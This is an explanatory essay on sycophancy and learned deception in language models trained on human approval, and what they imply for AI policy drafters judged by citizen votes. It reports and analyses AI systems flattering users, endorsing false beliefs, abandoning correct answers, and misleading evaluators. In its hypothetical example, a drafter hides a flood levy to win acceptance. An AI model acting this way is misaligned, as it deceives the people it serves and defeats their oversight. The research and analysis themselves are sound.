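# Sycophancy and learned deception in language models as evidence about AI policy drafters that optimize for citizen approval

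## A policy drafter judged by citizen approval, and why language models are cited as evidence

An approval-optimizing drafter is an AI system that writes policy proposals and that its operators train, or choose over rivals, based on how readily citizens accept its drafts. It belongs to a family of proposals for AI-assisted democracy in which a machine writes the drafts and the public keeps the power to accept, reject or contest them. Most of the worry about such a system comes from experience with large language models, the programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers have found that models trained this way tend to flatter their raters, and some experiments, which other researchers dispute, suggest that they also learn to mislead them. A drafter whose text has to win a vote is in a similar position,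 though how far these findings apply to it is an open question.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that uses data about the whole population to propose policies that people generally agree are far better than their politicians'. The society eventually lets Landru decide everything. Slater objects that citizens would then no longer authorize the decisions that shape their lives, which he considers a loss of autonomy even if Landru chooses exactly what they would have chosen. He would have the AI draft proposals and the public vote on them. The public would also have access to the reasons favouring each proposal over the alternatives, because he thinks people cannot authorize a policy if they know nothing about it or the reasons for it.

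Konya, Schirch and colleagues tested something close to this in a small trial, described in *Democratic policy development using collective dialogues and AI*. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, turned points of consensus from public dialogues into policy clauses, which experts and members of the public refined before a final vote. The researchers ran the process three times with the US public, on guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

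Governments now use AI mostly to help officials who are responsible for the text. The US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, according to Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026). Alberta reportedly used AI for the initial draft of its Whisky Act, which officials and legislative counsel then reviewed, according to Mondaq's *Distilled Law, Part 2*. No government seems to have announced a drafter trained on citizens' acceptance, and Stokel-Walker's (2026) survey of AI drafting tools, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, mentions none. However, McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, finds no regulations that limit the use of AI to write laws.

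In an invented example, a town on a river asks an AI drafter for a flood-defence plan. The engineers have already decided on a higher embankment and two floodgates, and every household will pay a levy of £150 a year for twenty years to fund them, whichever draft the town adopts. One draft states the levy in its opening paragraph. Another describes the same works and the same protection from flooding but doesn't mention the cost, though every sentence in it is true. Residents read only one draft and vote to accept or reject it. The draft that omits the levy gets 70% acceptance, compared with 52% for the one that states it. A draft's informed acceptance is the share of residents who would still accept it after learning its relevant costs, risks and alternatives. For the draft that omits the levy, that share is well below 70%, because many residents who accepted it would change their minds if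 they learned about the levy.

### The people as author and the people as editor

Citizens in this arrangement have only editorial control, meaning they can contest, amend or reject policy that others have written. The distinction between editing and writing policy comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. His *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) treats democracy as a way of making government follow public reasons, the considerations that everyone in a common debate accepts as relevant to policy. Government can fail at this by overlooking a policy that public reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or by adopting one that they do not support, which he calls a false positive. False positives typically occur because a faction has passed off its own interest as everyone's.

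Elections guard against false negatives, since candidates compete to find and propose policies that the public might want. Pettit calls this the authorial role of the people. To guard against false positives, individuals and groups who suspect that a decision serves a special interest must be able to challenge it before an impartial body, with some prospect of getting it amended or thrown out. In this role the people act as editors. Pettit compares the process to others that generate options and then test them. He also finds a precedent in James Harrington, the seventeenth-century English writer who wanted a small senate to propose measures and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them. An AI policy drafter judged by citizen approval would be very nearly Harrington's arrangement, with a machine in place of the senate.

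Editors have more power than their red pencils show. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, separates three kinds of control:

- Virtual control: editors could have stopped a piece and let it through, so they share responsibility for it.
- Inhibitory control: authors anticipate what the editors will object to and censor themselves.
- Interventional control: editors actually reject a piece, amend it or negotiate changes.

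Inhibitory control, in which an author anticipates its editors, matters most here. Pettit counts it as a gain for the public, and in ordinary politics it often is one. A drafter trained on acceptance does almost nothing except anticipate its editors. If residents dislike a levy, the drafter can propose cheaper works, or it can keep the works and leave the levy out of the text. When residents cannot see the levy, they lack the control that Pettit describes, and they have trained the drafter to hide it. Pettit knew the general danger, and his list of sources of false positives includes insiders who manage to conceal what goes on in the corridors of power.

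The AI arrangement also gives citizens less than Pettit's scheme does, because it hands to a machine the authorship that they exercise through elected representatives. Critics already think Pettit gives the people too small a role, and *Freedom and political form* argues that he leaves them out as a transformative actor. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) borrows his requirement that individuals share equally in control of the state, and concludes that a system which delegates political decisions to AI could not guarantee it. Roberta Metsola, President of the European Parliament, made a similar distinction in late 2026 when she told members that AI may help to draft amendments but that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

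An acceptance rate also cannot replace Pettit's modern editors, who are individuals with grievances and somewhere to take them, and who guard against abuses such as the tyranny of a majority. If the embankment floods one street of thirty houses to save the rest, no one can tell from a 70 per cent acceptance rate who objected or why.

### Three routes from approval to the drafter

Citizens' approval can shape a drafter through training. The operators record which drafts citizens accept and adjust the model to write more like them. After enough rounds, this changes the model itself, including how it writes drafts that nobody has voted on yet.

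Optimization for approval can also happen through best-of-N selection, which needs no retraining. The drafter writes N candidate plans, and the operators put forward the one with the highest predicted or actual approval, say from a poll of a few hundred residents. If a drafter that hasn't been trained for approval happens not to mention the levy in one draft out of ten, the operators will show the town such a draft much more often than that.

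Public approval influences drafters most slowly when it only determines which ones are replaced. A council that renews or cancels its supplier's contract according to how many drafts the public accepted is selecting among whole drafters, even if no supplier trains on a vote. Slater considers the extreme case of a society that votes once in fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He declines to say what the right interval is, though he holds that authorization has to be regular and informed. Such "approval elections" provide very little information about any single policy, so they steer a drafter far more weakly than training on thousands of separate judgments, but they still favour the drafter whose plans pleased people at the time.

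All of these routes require drafts that differ in appeal for reasons unrelated to their merit, and some ballot measures already do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* notes that in a yes-or-no vote even a popular idea can fail if the wording is slightly off, and offers this as a reason to let AI improve ballot initiatives. An approval-optimizing drafter could exploit the same sensitivity to wording.

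### How training on human ratings works

The standard form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that can already write competent text. Raters see two of its outputs for the same request and choose the one they prefer, and they do this many thousands of times. Asking them about every new output would cost too much, so developers use the recorded choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a number that predicts how much people will approve of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual mathematics. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the widely used Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

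P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either option. A one-point lead for A means that 73 per cent of raters choose it, and a two-point lead means that 88 per cent do. Training runs this calculation in reverse. If 73 per cent of residents who see both flood plans prefer the silent one, the reward model learns to score it about one point higher. The calculation uses only the residents' choices, so a resident who liked the clearer prose raises the score as much as one who liked not being asked for £150.

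In the last step, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favor outputs that score well. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the outputs drift from what the starting model would have written, because the reward model learned from outputs like the starting model's and its predictions become unreliable on others. Optimization pressure is how strongly the scores influence the language model, and a smaller penalty increases it. In best-of-N selection, more candidates means more optimization pressure.

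*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people conflate when they speak loosely of "human feedback."

| Quantity | For a language model | For the flood-defence plan |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | What the designers want, such as a correct answer, as experts without a time limit would establish it | Protection that is worth its full price to the town |
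| Human rating | The verdict of an individual with limited time | The share of residents who accept the draft they read |
| Training score | The reward model's prediction of that verdict | The predicted share |

The training score can diverge from the human rating, and the human rating can diverge from true quality. These two gaps have very different consequences. Wen and colleagues point to an older summarizing program that learned to maximize an automatic score and produced barely readable summaries. Anyone could see that the summaries were bad and reject them. Voters would likewise reject a flood plan that exploited a quirk of the reward model and read as gibberish. They would approve the silent draft, because its fault lies in the gap between the human rating and true quality, where the voters' own judgment is wrong. Replacing the reward model with real votes would make the training score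 match the human rating but would not fix this problem.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure of quality is less reliable once it becomes a target. Wen and colleagues state it for human approval. If the town's engineers wrote its past plans without studying which wordings win votes, acceptance may have tracked merit fairly closely, and a council could reasonably have taken it as a sign of a good plan. But once a machine searches hundreds of drafts for the most acceptable, some will rank near the top because they omit a levy, and the past correlation between acceptance and merit does not show whether those drafts are good.

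### The argument

The case for treating language models as evidence about policy drafters has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Models trained on human approval drift toward what their raters like to hear.
2. Where raters cannot check an output, approval can rise without any rise in quality, and misleading the raters is one way for it to rise.
3. A drafter judged by citizens works under relevantly similar conditions.
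4. Therefore citizens should expect flattering and misleading drafts from it.

Premise 1 is about sycophancy, which means endorsing a person's belief, or praising their work, more than the facts or merits warrant. Shapira and colleagues note that it often becomes more pronounced after training on human preferences, the stage developers use to correct a model's behaviour. In the town, if residents blamed the floods on upstream farmers, a sycophantic drafter would tell them they were right and build the plan around the farmers. If premises 1 and 3 hold, the drafter will produce flattering drafts even if premise 2 is false.

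The misleading drafts depend on premise 2, which is a stronger claim about learned deception. Learned deception here means behaviour acquired in training that wins approval by giving evaluators false beliefs, whether or not the model intends anything. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, and they warn that RLHF might make AI better at persuading people to accept biased policies on high-stakes issues. They add that a method meant to keep AI under control might leave people wrongly believing that they are in control, which would be a problem for any scheme that relies on citizens as editors. However, they tested models on reading questions and programming problems, where an answer key settles which outputs are wrong. Without an answer key for a flood-defence plan, it is harder for residents to catch a bad plan and harder to define one, since someone could hold that the right plan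 for a town is simply the one its people accept. The silent draft is a problem for that view, because the same people would be much less accepting of the plan if they learned one fact.

Premise 3 is an analogy between citizens and raters. Both have little time to judge a complicated text. Even specialists struggle with machine-written law. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that, according to lawyers in the US House of Representatives, fixing AI-drafted bills takes longer than drafting them. But a paid rater never has to live with the answer, while a resident of the town will be billed for the levy, may read about it in a local paper before the vote, and can complain to the council afterwards. How much this helps depends partly on timing. If residents first see the levy on a bill the following spring, the operators will already have recorded the draft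 as a success and may have trained on it.

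## Sycophancy in models trained on human approval

To check whether approval training makes models sycophantic, researchers first need a way to count sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues give one for the simplest case, in which the user believes something false. Let A be 1 when a response endorses the belief that the user's message conveys, and 0 when it doesn't. Then

sycophancy of a model = average of A over messages that convey a false belief.

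Users may state a belief outright or imply it through a question, such as why so many experts lie about the climate. A model that goes along with the user's belief in 30 of 100 such messages scores 0.3.

Shapira and colleagues want to exclude ordinary error, meaning the mistakes a model makes even when the user has expressed no opinion. The average alone can't do that, because an ignorant model will agree with mistaken users without any tendency to please them. Experimenters therefore often ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. The river town's drafter makes an ordinary error if it relies on an old map that understates the flood risk and gives every resident the same wrong figure. It is being sycophantic if it gives the right figure to residents who express no view, but a lower one to a resident who insists the river never floods.

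People also ask models to judge their poems, quarrels and principles, where "false" may not apply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy more broadly, as inappropriate agreement, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta. They first label the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable because it reports a personal experience. They then rate the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that called for correction, so a model can respect someone's faith or preferences without being rated sycophantic.

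*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a person tries to maintain in company. Polite people protect each other's face all the time, and a model can be polite in how it words its answer. Cheng and colleagues call this protection sycophantic when it is excessive, for instance when a model spares the user a correction that they need.

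Researchers have not settled on a definition of sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that researchers have applied the term to agreement with false claims, excessive praise and the withholding of criticism. The term may also cover more than one tendency. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from its fourteenth layer onward. A developer who trains away one kind of sycophancy may therefore leave the others in place.

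### Hard cases in the river town

Suppose a resident writes that her house is safe because the river has never reached her street, but engineers put the chance of a flood there at one in fifty each year, or about one in three over the twenty years of the levy. A courteous drafter can acknowledge her memory, which may be accurate, before giving her the figure. But her conclusion is false, and a drafter that drops her street from the plan to please her is being sycophantic.

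Another resident thinks that households on the hill shouldn't pay for protection they don't need. This is a disagreement about values, so a map can't settle it. If the drafter exempts the hill because most residents agree with him, it is deferring to their values, which may or may not be a fault in a policy. But if the drafter tells him that he is right and tells his neighbour by the river that everyone should pay, its answer depends on who is asking. Researchers can test for this without deciding who is right, because a model that assures both parties to a conflict that they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever wrote to it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 matched pairs of posts, each pair describing the same personal conflict from opposing sides.

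Suppose a resident who is nervous about speaking at the public meeting asks the drafter for encouragement. She hasn't asked for an assessment, and the drafter endorses nothing false by telling her that the council ought to hear from her. But if her speech put the levy at £300 a year instead of £150 and the drafter praised her research, that undeserved praise would lead her to give the wrong figure in public.

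### The first measurements

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, suggested in 2021 that training on human judgments might produce wrong answers that appeal to evaluators. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues demonstrated sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each test question came with a short biography of an invented user, such as a 38-year-old doctoral student in computer science. The biography stated or implied the user's views on politics, philosophy or language research. The model chose between fixed answers, and the researchers counted how often it chose the one the user would favour.

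Larger models matched the user's views more often, but this result gave little support to the theory that approval training was the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found that large models already agreed with users before any RLHF, and that RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. Later evidence was mixed. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found sycophancy in large models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and found that further training to follow instructions increased it. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated part of the 2022 test on OpenAI's models and found clear agreement only in those with later training.

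Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from multiple-choice tests to the sort of thing people ask chatbots to do. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks:

- Feedback: the assistants commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.
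- Challenge: after the assistant answered a factual question, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- Suggested answers: the user offered an answer while professing to be unsure of it. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27%, in Meta's LLaMA 2, while GPT-4 was the hardest to sway.
- Repeated mistakes: the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, as in attributing John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. The assistants could identify the real poet when asked, but often went along with the error.

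These results establish that assistants on the market were sycophantic. To find out whether human ratings were responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated the weight of each feature in the raters' choices:

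P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight is α, and σ is the S-shaped curve that reward models use to turn scores into probabilities. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons that were not used to fit it. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted a rater's choice, though not always the best. The effect was small, since no feature raised a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

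Even a small preference can matter if training optimizes for it, so Sharma and colleagues tested how optimization affected sycophancy. As Anthropic's reinforcement learning for Claude 2 went on, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N selection, with up to 32 candidates, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

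The hardest test of the Claude 2 reward model in "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers generated 4,096 responses that agreed with the user and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model preferred these false responses to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Encouragingly, it usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, though for the most difficult misconceptions it still chose the false response in 45% of cases. Crowd-workers, who didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

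### Before or after approval training

Much of the early disagreement comes from comparing models at different stages of training. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts how a text will continue. They then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate example answers, followed by preference optimization, which includes RLHF. Yao and colleagues tested 13 openly available models from five families, including several versions from intermediate stages, on multiple-choice questions with and without a suggested wrong answer.

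Researchers measured how far the suggestion moved the model and how strongly the model initially favoured its own answer. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the movement is at least as large as its initial lead. Suppose a suggestion moves two models by 2 points on a log-odds scale. The model with a lead of 1 will switch and the one with a lead of 5 won't, though the user influenced both equally. Fine-tuning and preference optimization increase these leads, often several-fold. Finished assistants can therefore change their answers less often than base models, and so look less sycophantic, while giving a user's opinion at least as much weight.

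With that correction, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the finished version ranked sources in the same direction as its base model. Giving up an answer under challenge came mostly from later training. The three base models the researchers could test this way largely kept their answers when the user asked if they were sure. The finished assistants dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative, the assistants adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases.

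Later training includes more than approval training, though. In the Tülu-3 family, the model trained only to imitate example answers was the quickest to give in, and preference optimization reduced this tendency. In the OLMo-2 family, the tendency grew at every stage. The models were also small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters in the main tests, and each answered with a single letter.

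*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) found the same weakness in six larger commercial models asked to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the user contradicted them, the models abandoned a correct judgment in 13% to 27.5% of trials and corrected a wrong one far less often. The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 6.3 percentage points, but its rates of changed answers imply about twice that, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

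The first premise of the argument about drafters therefore needs weaker wording. Approval training sometimes strengthens sycophancy, but base models partly have the tendency already, so a town's drafter could be sycophantic even if it was never trained on votes. Whether approval training strengthens or weakens the tendency depends on which of the model's existing answers raters score highest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

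The best-known case of sycophancy in a product involved GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

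OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It said that, besides flattering people, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, stored memories about users and recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings had probably made the problem worse.

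This gives limited support to the link between approval and sycophancy, because OpenAI described its assessment as early and neither post reports a test that removed only the thumbs-up reward. In a comment collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, still considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

The posts are more conclusive about testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over a model's behaviour even when user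 trials look good. Asking people whether they like a model will not reveal that it has become too good at winning their approval, and a council's poll on the flood plan would have the same weakness.

### Measuring it without an answer key

People often bring chatbots problems that have no correct answer. Cheng and colleagues built a test for such cases, called ELEPHANT, from 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o labeled every response, after the researchers had checked a sample of its labels against those of human annotators.

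| Behaviour | Models' answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope, with no real change in the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

Not all of the difference is sycophancy in the strict sense. Hedged language may be mere politeness, and since people accepted the user's framing 60% of the time, that framing was presumably often reasonable. The second part of the test is stricter. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's top-voted comment found the poster at fault, the models still took the poster's side in 42% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. A Reddit comment is a rough standard for right and wrong, but its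 writer has no reason to please the poster. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best on ELEPHANT, although an earlier study with a different test ranked it the most sycophantic, so a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its score on another.

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that flattery is a social act, yet none of the studies they reviewed had asked people whether a model's answers came across as sycophantic. They suggest using a term such as "agreeableness bias" until researchers do ask. The objection is strong for measures of tone, since a machine judge may penalize warmth that people find ordinary. It matters much less for false claims. If a drafter falsely assures a resident that her house is safe, she misjudges the risk whether or not she feels flattered, and she may be most misled when she doesn't notice the flattery.

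*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports four studies that developed a questionnaire for people to rate how sycophantic a model seems. Models instructed to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three of its components, so the ratings do reflect the behaviour. Of these components, excitement was associated with a favourable impression of the model, but obsequiousness was not. Readers may therefore like an AI drafter that sounds enthusiastic but dislike one that fawns.

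Other experiments look at the effect on users. Cheng (2025) points out that unwarranted affirmation can encourage people to act on a selective view of their conflicts. The work later appeared in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a title that gives its main finding. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments comparing a chatbot that supported users' views with an impartial one and, in two of the studies, with one that argued back. All the chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so differences in friendliness should not explain the result. But the supportive chatbot agreed with users whether or not they were right, so the experiments measure the effects of affirmation in general, including when users deserved it.

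### What raters reward, and what a profile adds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied where sycophancy comes from, but separated deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. They used an AI grader, which matched human judgments on about 92% of examples, to examine three sets of human preferences, including the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had studied. For each set, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture differing values.

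Raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right. In the Anthropic data, they favoured it by 14.5 points for valid factual claims and by 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships. This weakens the idea that human raters simply teach models to flatter. But a model rewarded for many cases of deserved agreement might still learn to agree when it shouldn't. Chatbot Arena is an exception to the pattern, and its voters are the closest of the three groups of raters to citizens choosing what they like. They favoured agreement by 23.4 points for invalid moral and personal claims.

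Replacing human raters with an AI judge would not necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that scored answers for qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony. Another model had written the scoring rules, some of which explicitly rewarded agreement. One favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite quality. The researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

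Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, without any training. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, it raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The models agreed inappropriately far more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2%) than with those who seemed open to it (14.0%). Without a profile, rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some recent models had almost no problem to begin with. The users were synthetic and the questions deliberately provocative, so these figures are useful for comparing models under pressure but are a poor estimate of everyday behaviour.

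### Political sycophancy

Political sycophancy means matching a user's party or ideology. Perez and colleagues tested for it in 2022 by giving models invented biographies of the user and checking whether the answers moved to that person's side. Researchers still use this method. Most political questions have no answer key. Cheng and colleagues note that some tests instead compare a model's response to a claim such as "The government should never increase taxes" with the spread of opinion in the population. This can reveal a model that shifts with each user, but not which answer is correct.

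Batzner and colleagues add that persona tests may confuse sycophancy with personalization, or proper adjustment to the person asking. Whether an adjustment is proper depends largely on the question. If a resident who has always voted for lower taxes asks which flood plan would suit him, the drafter should take his politics into account. But his politics are irrelevant if he asks whether £150 a year will cover the cost of the embankment, and a drafter that gives him a gloomier answer than it gives his neighbour is being sycophantic.

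Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide the nearest figures for what raters reward, though their category, contested moral and personal claims, is wider than party politics. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in the Anthropic data and 3.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers suspect that these gaps differ partly because each group understood its task differently. Chatbot Arena voters may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may have judged with other people's values in mind.

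## How optimization enlarges a bias in what people approve

Sharma and colleagues found that raters mildly prefer responses that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn a mild preference into a large change in behaviour, and when it does the opposite. Their main theorems apply to any measurable feature of an output, so they cover the omission of a levy from a flood plan as well as agreement with a false belief.

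### How training reweights what a drafter already writes

RLHF is a compromise between scoring well and staying close to the starting model. If the algorithm finds the best possible compromise, each output's probability becomes

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

Here β is the optimization pressure. Z is the average of e^(β × score) over the starting model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every gap between scores.

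Suppose 20% of the starting model's flood plans omit the levy, and people prefer a plan that omits it over one that includes it 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score one unit higher. The odds of omission start at 1 to 4. Training at a pressure of 1 multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7, which raises the share of plans that omit the levy to 40%. The table gives the share at higher pressures and for two other cases.

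| Starting share of omitting drafts | Effect of omission on score | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One unit higher | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| 20% | One unit lower | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.1% | One unit higher | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2% |

Training therefore makes the drafter more candid if residents penalize omission, and less candid if they reward it. The size of the change depends on the pressure and on how often the drafter omitted the levy before training. If it omitted the levy once in a thousand drafts, a pressure of 3 would raise that rate twentyfold, but only to about 2%. A pressure of 7 would raise it to 52%.

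Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let g be 1 if a draft omits the levy and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the share of omitting drafts = Cov(g, e^(β × score)) ÷ Z

A behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance, taken over the starting model's drafts, is positive. For omission, that means omitting drafts have a higher average weight e^(β × score) than candid ones. If p is the starting share of omitting drafts, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of omitting and candid drafts, the share changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z. At a pressure of 1, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 ÷ 1.34, or about 20 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never does something, so a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes tends to become only slightly more sycophantic.

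When pressure is weak, only average scores matter. The change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the difference between the average scores of drafts with and without the levy, which comes to 1.6 points at a pressure of 0.1. An operator could predict the first effects of training by comparing these two averages.

Strong pressure favours the highest-scoring drafts, which can belong to the type with the lower average score. Suppose every omitting draft scores 1, while 95% of candid drafts score 0 and the other 5% explain the levy so well that they score 3. Omitting drafts have the higher average, and at a pressure of 1 their share rises from 20% to 26%. At a pressure of 2 it falls to 8%, because the few excellent candid drafts now make up most of the output. Strong pressure can also favour a rare bad draft. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in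 which the reward is positively correlated with true acceptability across the starting model's outputs, but the least acceptable output, which makes up 2% of them, gets the highest reward. Heavy optimization would therefore favour that output.

### Selection without training

Best-of-N selection has a similar effect without changing the model. It is also the method of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups to endorse. For each draft, let U be the share of the starting model's drafts that score no higher. Shapira and colleagues show that

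change in the share of omitting drafts = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Raising U to a high power leaves substantial weight only on drafts near the top of the ranking. If every draft that omits the levy outranks every candid one, the operators pick a candid draft only when all N drafts are candid. With four drafts, the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chosen draft omits the levy 59% of the time. With sixteen, it omits the levy 97% of the time. If every candid draft instead outranks every omitting one, the operators pick an omitting draft from four less than 0.2% of the time.

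Selection uses only the ranking, so a tiny but perfectly consistent preference for omission would produce the same 97% as a strong one. If only 0.1% of drafts omitted the levy, the selected draft would omit it 1.6% of the time under best-of-16, but 63% of the time if the operators searched a thousand candidates. This result describes the selection procedure itself, whereas the formula for training assumes an idealized algorithm.

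### From residents' votes to the score

The reward gap comes from the votes used to train the reward model. Comparisons between two candid drafts, or between two that omit the levy, don't show whether residents prefer omission, so Shapira and colleagues consider only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. For each pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, which is the score difference that would explain the raters' choices. They then average the log-odds across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

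Drafts that omit the levy can win most of the votes against candid drafts and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten of them hide the levy smoothly and win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth is so clumsy that only 1% of residents choose it. Together they win 54% of votes, but the clumsy ones score so badly that the average is about 0.09 below that of candid drafts. Very weak pressure therefore makes omission slightly less common, but a pressure of 1 raises its share from 20% to 25%, because training nearly eliminates the clumsy omissions and makes the smooth ones more common. Residents who punish only the omissions they notice would teach the drafter to hide the levy better.

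Real preferences may not fit the formula, and the reward model then predicts some choices wrongly. Shapira and colleagues show that a large enough bias persists despite these errors. If all actual and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by five percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.56 guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement. Below that threshold, the bias can disappear or reverse.

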